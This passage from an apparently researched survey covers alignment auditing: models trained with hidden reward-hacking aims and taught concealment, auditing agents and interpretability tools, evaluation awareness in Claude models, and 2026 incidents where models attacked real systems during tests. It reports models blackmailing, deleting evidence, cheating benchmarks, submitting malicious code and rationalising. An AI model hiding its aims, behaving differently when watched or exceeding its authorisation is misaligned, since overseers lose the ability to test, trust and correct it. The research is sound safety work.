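Some quick recoveries may also be artefacts of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made an open model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to reverse this with only 40 safe examples. The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They worked mainly with one model and one dataset, so this does not refute OpenAI's result, but it shows how easily a model can learn something other than what its trainers intended.

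Steering one trait also does not necessarily repair the others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model with 70 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty made it more honest than the original model, but at least 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately. It finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

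### Why the persona feature gave more control

Nadaf also tried three ways of removing the persona from the weights of models that were already misaligned. All three failed, so these results don't show that characters are easier to edit than facts. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona directions from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights, but these directions accounted for only 0.3% of the changes, and misalignment did not fall. In another, Nadaf cleared the directions from the weights that write to the residual stream, then steered the model towards the persona with increasing strength. The edited model began to misbehave at the same steering strength as the unedited one. Removing the directions from the activations while a misaligned model was answering worked better, but eliminated only about a third of the misbehaviour. The directions had determined whether the character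 formed, but they were a poor guide to which weights to edit afterwards, much as causal tracing was a poor guide to which weights to edit for facts.

The persona features gave more control mainly because of how Wang and colleagues chose them. They steered with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ones that changed the behaviour, so they had already tested the intervention they meant to use. Causal tracing finds layers that help restore the original answer, but researchers used it to choose where to insert a different one. ROME's success fits this explanation, because its new value also comes from a direct search for one that makes the model output "Paris". That search worked at nearly every layer, whether or not the fact seemed to be stored there.

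The persona researchers also had an easier target. Many kinds of bad answer share a direction, so one adjustment can affect them all, and it doesn't matter if it affects a few more. Someone editing a fact has to change one association without changing those most closely related to it. Blocking the persona became just as difficult once researchers wanted the model to learn the narrow task without picking up the broad character.

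## Auditing a model with a deliberately hidden aim

The OpenAI researchers who found the toxic persona knew that their models misbehaved and had questions that brought the misbehaviour out. An auditor usually has neither advantage, and has no known answer to check against when an audit finds nothing. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a case with a known answer by planting a fault themselves, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained a model to pursue a secret aim, and four teams who did not know the aim tried to find it. Three succeeded, although later work suggests that they relied heavily on the training data. In the largest comparison since then, well-designed questioning found more planted faults than tools that look inside the model.

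### Planting the aim

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, such as scoring flattery too highly, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them at the user's expense. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this as a secret aim.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) continued training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The fictitious paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences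 and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B so that outsiders could study the result. They left five of the biases out of the later training, and the model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. The aim included concealment, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training may have flaws. Automated questioning often got the model to reveal its aim before the concealment training, but almost never afterwards.

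### The blind exercise

Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers, told VentureBeat that the original model took several months to build. Three of the four teams received its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

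Access clearly helped, but the result does not show which kind of access mattered, because all three teams had both the weights and the data.

Unusual prompts could reveal something about the model's biases without either. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues found such leaks in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when it continued a text that described "the assistant" in the third person. Even at 1.2%, a hundred samples would contain at least one leak about 70% of the time, though the auditor would have to recognise it. Neither method worked on the Llama copy after its concealment training, so an auditor could not rely on them.

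### Automated auditors and the training data

A human team can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model and let it chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning and read autoencoder features. In one run, the agent suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often. It asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

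A single agent run uncovered the hidden aim 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so part of the difficulty is probably identifying the correct report. The researchers warn that the agent's results on this game may be unrepresentative because they developed the agent on it.

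Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on data that left them out. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as an index to the invented documents. Such an index would still help a company audit its own model, but only if the fault came from identifiable documents that the company had kept.

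Results on the Llama copy were slightly better. Sheshadri and colleagues used an autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, and found one feature that became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or exploited other biases. The feature was also active on the documents describing those biases. But in the original Llama it responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they do not know whether an auditor would have understood the feature.

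### Asking what the activations mean

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The question reaches the oracle as ordinary text, with a few question marks in front of it as placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

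h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from any source are added at a similar strength. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the software doubles v and adds (6, 8).

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, which had them answer questions about the instructions a model had received, classify texts (such as by whether a review was positive), and predict the words just before or after the activations. None of the examples involved a model with a planted secret. Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with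 52% for the best earlier one. The best method that didn't use the internals, which had the model complete a user message beginning "The secret is", still scored highest on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

An oracle can also succeed without reading anything that could be called a thought. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it may instead reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which anyone with the transcript could do more easily. To address this, the paper proposes improving the set of training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions at once. Reconstruction is less of a concern for the secret words, because they never appeared in the text.

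A question can also give the answer away. Asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle may guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short written description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for an accurate round trip:

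score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always returning the average activation. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well on reconstruction and still contain false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that training does not favor a true detail over a false one if both lead to the same reconstruction. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text did not mention. Themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by changing the method, but found that prolonged training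 made some auditing abilities worse.

The descriptions did help an auditing agent find the original hidden aim. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent without the training data identified the aim 12–15% of the time when it had the descriptions. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found this described as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic data showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting it to the model's other habits.

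This is the best evidence from the game that internal access can reveal an aim by itself, but there are two complications. The network writing the descriptions began as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained the invented paper, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. Auditors of a real model could also start from a copy of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the marking rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from the internals. They finalized the new rules using 22 reports they had marked by hand, then applied them to every run.

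When the agent could search the early training data, it often entered "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The descriptions gave no benefit in this case. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed misbehaviour came from later stages of training and looked mainly there.

### Fifty-six planted faults

The success rates of these auditing agents were all measured on one hidden aim, which might happen to suit one tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations on AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They trained the models to keep quiet about it either by imitating answers that gave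 nothing away or by a method that also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool had a helper model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, and this raised success to 58.0%. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because steered models reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

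The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. The table gives the average change when the agent had one of the five internal tools as well as chat.

| Behaviour taught through | Concealment taught by | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Penalising confessions too | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | about +1 point |
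| Conversations | Penalising confessions too | −3.8 points |

Despite the average, internal tools helped with some models. One group of models was sceptical about specific laws to regulate AI. On the easiest version, audits identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the helper-written prompting tools. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped reveal this, but having the model write user messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

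The agent also failed to follow up on useful evidence. On models that cheated at programming by hardcoding the answers to the tests, it saw features about competitive programming but still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The prompting tools also had a helper, and without one they did no better than chat. AuditBench therefore measures how well one fairly small model used these tools in early 2026, and a stronger agent might get much better results from them.

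*Introspection Adapters* (2026) later reported a better result on the same 56 models. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to make a model report behaviours it has learned. Averaged over the kinds of training, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that used the model's internals. The adapter requires access to the model's weights, but using it doesn't involve interpreting activations.

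### Planted faults and natural ones

An aim that researchers trained in over a few days may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of AuditBench, citing evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural fault might be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using secret-word models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat. Success on AuditBench also depended on how the behaviours were trained in. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same.

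Planted faults are in some ways harder to find than natural ones, because researchers trained these models repeatedly to withstand questioning, which a natural fault might not do. But the AuditBench agent knew there was something to find, and every model had a fault, so the test did not measure false positives. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A researcher working with an auditing agent correctly identified the three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, five models is a small test, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

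Researchers usually defend planted faults on the grounds that nothing else supplies a known answer. Biologists accept a similar limitation when they study mice, but they can check the results in people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that safety researchers have no such check, because the dangerous models they worry about do not exist yet. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted fault. This guards against choosing a tool that suits only one kind, but not against the possibility that all planted faults differ from real ones in the same way.

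*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to get known answers about behaviour that nobody planted. The system collects odd behaviour from ordinary transcripts, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common across 30 responses. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function, apparently because the parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake. Another model then read the transcript and judged whether a proposed edit would make a large difference. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15.

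Some of the judges could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, all chosen because they had helped in games with planted faults. Judges did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both, and the output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The result held for two target models and three families of judge.

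This result does not settle whether natural faults are harder to find, because the task changed as well as the faults. These judges had to predict the effect of editing a visible prompt, while the earlier auditors had to discover something a model was hiding. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, defend the company's audits in a similar way. They point out that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, and that auditors often want to know what a model believed, which no prompt edit can directly confirm. They still find the result discouraging and advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

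Such a tool has helped to explain at least one fault that arose naturally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. For one of these questions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training questions into English and left the answers in the original language, and they later found training data of this kind. The descriptions gave them an idea of what to look for in the data, although the fault itself was visible from outside.

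## Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it knew it was being tested

An audit is less informative if the model can tell it is being audited. Anthropic encountered this problem in September 2025 while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model did almost nothing wrong on tests that had exposed serious misbehaviour in earlier models, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent the suspicion of being tested, and suppressed them by steering. On one set of tests, misbehaviour then rose from zero to as much as 8–9%. Recognising the tests therefore seems to explain part of the model's good results, though probably not all of them.

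### Good results that were hard to trust

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests set in fictional companies. In these tests the model could, for example, blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a crime. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 consistently did such things, while Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 runs.

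Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In one conversation, a simulated user kept abandoning their political opinions as soon as Sonnet 4.5 questioned them. The third time, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". Remarks or refusals like this appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI agent that acts out scenarios with the model.

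Outside testers saw the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time without prompting, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. When asked directly whether a scenario was a test, Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate as its predecessors, so the older models could probably recognise tests too but rarely mentioned it. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 on tasks where other models deceived up to 12% of the time. It could not rule out that awareness of being tested was partly responsible, because in some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

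Discarding the runs in which the model voices suspicion and scoring the rest isn't a reliable remedy. Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in every run of a test of research sabotage, so there would have been nothing left to score. This method also fails if the model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Telling the model that the scenario is real doesn't help much either, since a test could easily include the same assurance.

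### Looking for unspoken suspicion

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared the finished version with an earlier snapshot, saved during the later stages of training. They ran both on the same tests and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features had become more active, much as OpenAI's researchers had done to find the toxic persona. Activity increased most for a feature representing fake or suspicious content on two of the four sets of misalignment tests, and the same feature was in the top five on the other two. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also became more active. On ordinary documents, the features barely changed.

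For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so these features could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being in a test. The comparison also showed that a feature for harmful AI characters who talk mystically had weakened, which Anthropic takes as a sign that some of the improvement was genuine.

A second method exaggerates the difference between two models. For each possible next token, it computes

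amplified score = score from Sonnet 4.5 + α × (score from Sonnet 4.5 − score from Sonnet 4)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, while both give another word 4. Sonnet 4.5 would normally be more likely to say the other word. With α at 1, the score for "test" rises to 5 and the other word's score stays at 4, so the amplified model is more likely to say "test".

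In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 began analysing a company's problem as if it were real, but the amplified version called it a scenario that seemed designed to put pressure on the model. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was already inclined to suspect a test even when it didn't say so, but it doesn't show that the suspicion affected what the model did.

### Suppressing the suspicion

To test that, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four that had grown during training and one for living in a simulation or a dream. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every token. They chose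 the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled transcripts.

The main test used 100 honeypots, which are staged temptations to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. A scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused and said it would be open about what had happened. When the researchers suppressed a direction representing being in a test rather than a conversation, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The original refusal had not mentioned a test, so the model may have refused partly because it suspected one without saying so.

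| Test | Voiced suspicion, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions significantly reduced voiced suspicion on the honeypots, but only some increased misbehaviour. The highest misbehaviour rate for any direction was the 8–9% above, and most of the others gave 1–5% or zero. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Recognising the test could therefore explain much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the honeypots, but only a small part of its improvement on sabotage.

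Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might disrupt its good behaviour, so the researchers also steered with ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's stated suspicion of being tested less than the chosen ones did, and they caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the direction of steering mattered as well as its strength. The control is weaker for the four directions made from prompts, because their lengths varied and the random features were not scaled to match them.

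The researchers then tried the same directions in 50 of the automated auditor's longer scenarios, with weaker steering. Several increased the auditor's scores for misaligned behaviour, and the strongest had much larger effects than random features. In one scenario, the model ran a mine that was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it recognised that this was a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it described the poisonings as "a manageable trade-off" and kept production going. But the steered model was never more misaligned overall than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 without steering.

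Suppressing the suspicion of being tested had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 did on the honeypots. Later training seems to have improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

### What else the steering may have changed

The random features rule out general disruption as the main cause, but the chosen directions might still represent more than suspicion of a test. Anthropic accepts that they might also represent something about ethics, though it thinks this is unlikely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour.

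The feature for fake or suspicious content responds to false statements and invented terms of all kinds, and makes the model more likely to write "fraud". So suppressing it might make a model less wary of any dubious instruction, whether or not it suspects a test. Most of the misbehaviour consisted of going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, as we would expect from a model that had become too trusting. A model in real use would still have its normal wariness, so the steered results could exaggerate the risk.

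Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the honeypot about the students, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. But impaired reasoning cannot explain every case, because in another scenario the steered model wrote that it was violating the company's policy on user data and then used the data anyway.

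The results could also understate the risk. Steering along a direction might affect whether the model mentions a test more than whether it recognises one, so a steered model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. Nobody has an independent measure of what the model believed, so it might misbehave more than 8–9% of the time if it were convinced that a situation was real.

The researchers also checked whether the four features that had grown during training predicted behaviour without steering. They had the earlier snapshot answer each of the 100 honeypots ten times. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the variation from one run to the next.

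Evidence from outside these experiments also suggests that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for the better scores. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved on tests it could not have told apart from real use.

Testing this kind of steering on a case with a known answer would help show whether it works as intended. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations, so researchers know what the steering should reveal.

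Despite these doubts, the audit has become a standard example of useful interpretability, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites it when explaining its own change of strategy. The results of a safety test had become unclear, and a simple method recovered some of the information. The method needed access to the activations but no detailed account of how the model recognised tests. The steering did not even require the autoencoder, since the direction from "real" to "fictional" was among those that increased several kinds of misbehaviour in the longer audits. The result also helped the people deciding whether to release the model, because it showed that Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as its predecessors, or better, when its suspicion was suppressed.

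### Does it still work on newer models?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case Study* that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned evaluations unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, so awareness did not rise with every release.

Steering also affected at least two later models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic reports that suppressing the direction representing testing rather than conversation made the model voice less awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research had tested the same model and found nothing egregious, but the model voiced so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think its tests could provide much evidence either way without substantial further work.

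In April 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested. A companion page, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that steering the model to suppress this awareness made it more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from developers, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

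These experiments require access that outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need it because a deceptive model could otherwise appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed.

It is unclear whether steering still works on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes its behaviour. The card does report how common awareness is. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the internal evidence linked this suspicion to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

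A model's suspicion that it is being tested would not matter much if it behaved the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its constitution. For Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic reported that tests could largely be told apart from real use by the model's activations, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

The latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, may be more sensitive to whether it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested its sensitivity without looking inside the model, by adding a sentence to a honeypot's prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, compared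 with 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding benchmark.

The experiment took a couple of days and used one honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also measured only what happens when a model becomes more certain that it is being tested. Anthropic used steering to try to answer the harder question of how the same model would act if it didn't suspect a test.

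Independent testing points to the same problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only suspicion linked to a choice and comes from different scenarios. But testers who wanted to score only the runs without suspicion would have only about 40 out of every 1,000 left. Experts the institute interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) had already disagreed about whether honeypot results meant anything.

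## Investigating the security incidents of 2026 and monitoring models from the inside

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and government testers found that models had attacked real systems while taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software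 project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no real-world harm resulted.

The Claude models were running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. They also had internet access, by mistake in Anthropic's own tests and by design in UK AISI's. Better isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it would not have explained why the models acted as they did. The test is badly built if a model attacks a company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, but the model itself has a serious fault if it suspects that the company is real and attacks anyway. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August UK AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

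### What the transcripts and replays showed

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company now thinks it was wrong to infer what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing.

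Most of the evidence against Mythos 5 comes from its text. Investigators took each result the model had received during its run, showed it on its own to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

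The investigators also replayed the run from chosen points after editing what the model had just seen. When they added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding the model which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

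Mythos 5's answers to questions were unreliable too. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

All of these tests rely on the model's inputs and outputs. They show that the model's stated belief had little influence on what it did, but they can't show whether it had doubts when it wrote that everything was simulated. Its activations might help answer that question.

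### What the activations added

Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of texts. If an activation resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even while writing something confident. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce.

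In sentences describing the environment as simulated, T-lens readings for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly raised at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The text itself contained no hedging. The autoencoder gave a similar result. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise the question.

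This evidence is suggestive but weak. The T-lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points, and the word "real" in a description can be ambiguous. One description mentioned a "real" checkout page when the model had written about a simulated one, but "real" might mean only that the page worked like a normal checkout page. Another description explicitly called the network real, which is less ambiguous. Autoencoder descriptions also sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic gives more weight to cases where both tools point to the same concept.

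The investigators then looked for signs that the model was rationalising, or building a case for something it was already inclined to do. They took 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and had the autoencoder describe each one five times. They counted a signal as stable if it appeared on at least ten tokens in at least three of the five attempts. Only 103 answers (4%) met this threshold. Anthropic notes that these could also have an innocent explanation, because the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise the text.

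A comparison in another incident partly addresses this objection. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, usually answered that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those answers it carried on anyway, and 10 of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable signal. These answers are the right kind of control, but there may have been few of them. The model stopped in only 15 of its answers to that question, and if the signal appeared at the same rate of about 5%, a set of 15 would contain none roughly half the time.

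Investigating Claude Opus 4.7's incident required no such tools, because the text was enough to show that the model had misjudged its authorisation. The model wrote openly that it had found a real website, and it assumed that the site was part of the exercise. In replays, it engaged with the site about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real did not change that rate. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was just reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

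Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The finding of biased reasoning does not depend on the activations, which add some reason to suspect that the model was less certain than it claimed. The replays had already made that plausible. The investigators did not find a single root cause in training. They saw biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on.

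UK AISI's case led to two more investigations in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the company's interpretability team lists the assessment among its recent forensic work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test for UK AISI as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. What the model believed is therefore less decisive, since its own admission of harm did not reliably restrain it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

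What a model believes about its environment still matters for judging the newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The same doubt arose with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering the models away from suspecting a test would be an obvious way to investigate it here.

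### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

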